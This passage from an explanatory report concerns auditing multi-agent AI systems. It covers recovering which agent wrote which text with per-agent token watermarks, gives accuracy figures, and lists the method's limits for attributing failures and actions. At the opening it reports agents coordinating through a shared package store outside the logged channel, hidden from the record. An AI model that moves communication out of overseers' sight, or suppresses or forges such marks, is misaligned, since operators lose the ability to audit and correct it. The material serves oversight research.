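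Deleting a message from a sealed record leaves a gap that Audita can report as uncertainty, but a change that never passed through the channel leaves no gap. OpenAI's agents used their package store to communicate outside the channel, so a complete record of their official messages would have missed much of their coordination. An operator could reduce the risk by recording every read and write of shared files, but would have to do the same for every other route between the agents.

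### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

Implicit execution tracing, the marking method mentioned earlier, may show which agent wrote each part of a joint report, even if an investigator has only the final text. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains how the method works.

Each agent has its own secret key. For each position in the text, the key assigns every possible token a small score, and the software slightly favors tokens with high scores. An auditor who has all the keys calculates the score of each written token under each key. The average score should be near zero for the wrong keys and clearly positive for the right one. If a different key starts to give the highest average, that suggests another agent has taken over.

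The auditor needs enough tokens to distinguish the mark from chance, but a long passage may mix the work of several agents. In tests, windows of 64 tokens worked best. Windows of 16 gave too little evidence, while windows of 256 blurred the boundaries between agents.

The method is roughly 82% to 87% accurate on individual tokens, compared with 74.4% to 84.2% for two existing watermarking methods that Nian and colleagues adapted for the task. Language models that had to divide the unmarked text among the agents were at most about 32% accurate.

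Identifying which agent wrote a message is easier than identifying which agent was responsible for the failure. On Who&When cases with names intact and the marks in place, a small model identified the responsible agent 33% to 54% of the time. With all names removed and no marks, its accuracy fell to between 0% and 4%. Using the marks to recover the names raised accuracy only to the 21% to 24% already mentioned, which is below the roughly 36% expected from picking an agent at random in largely the same cases.

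The method also requires every agent to use its key while it writes, and Nian and colleagues did not test agents that suppress or forge the marks. Ordinary editing can weaken the marks too. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by more than five percentage points.

These marks are much less useful for actions. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give three reasons:

- A log of actions usually keeps the tool call and its arguments but loses most of the tokens that carried the mark.
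- An agent makes far fewer decisions than it writes tokens. In one set of tasks, they counted only about 1.4 usable decisions per task.
- Often only one tool is suitable, so favoring another for the sake of a mark could make the task fail.

If cleanup.py survived, it might carry the document agent's mark, but a short script may contain too few tokens to identify its author.
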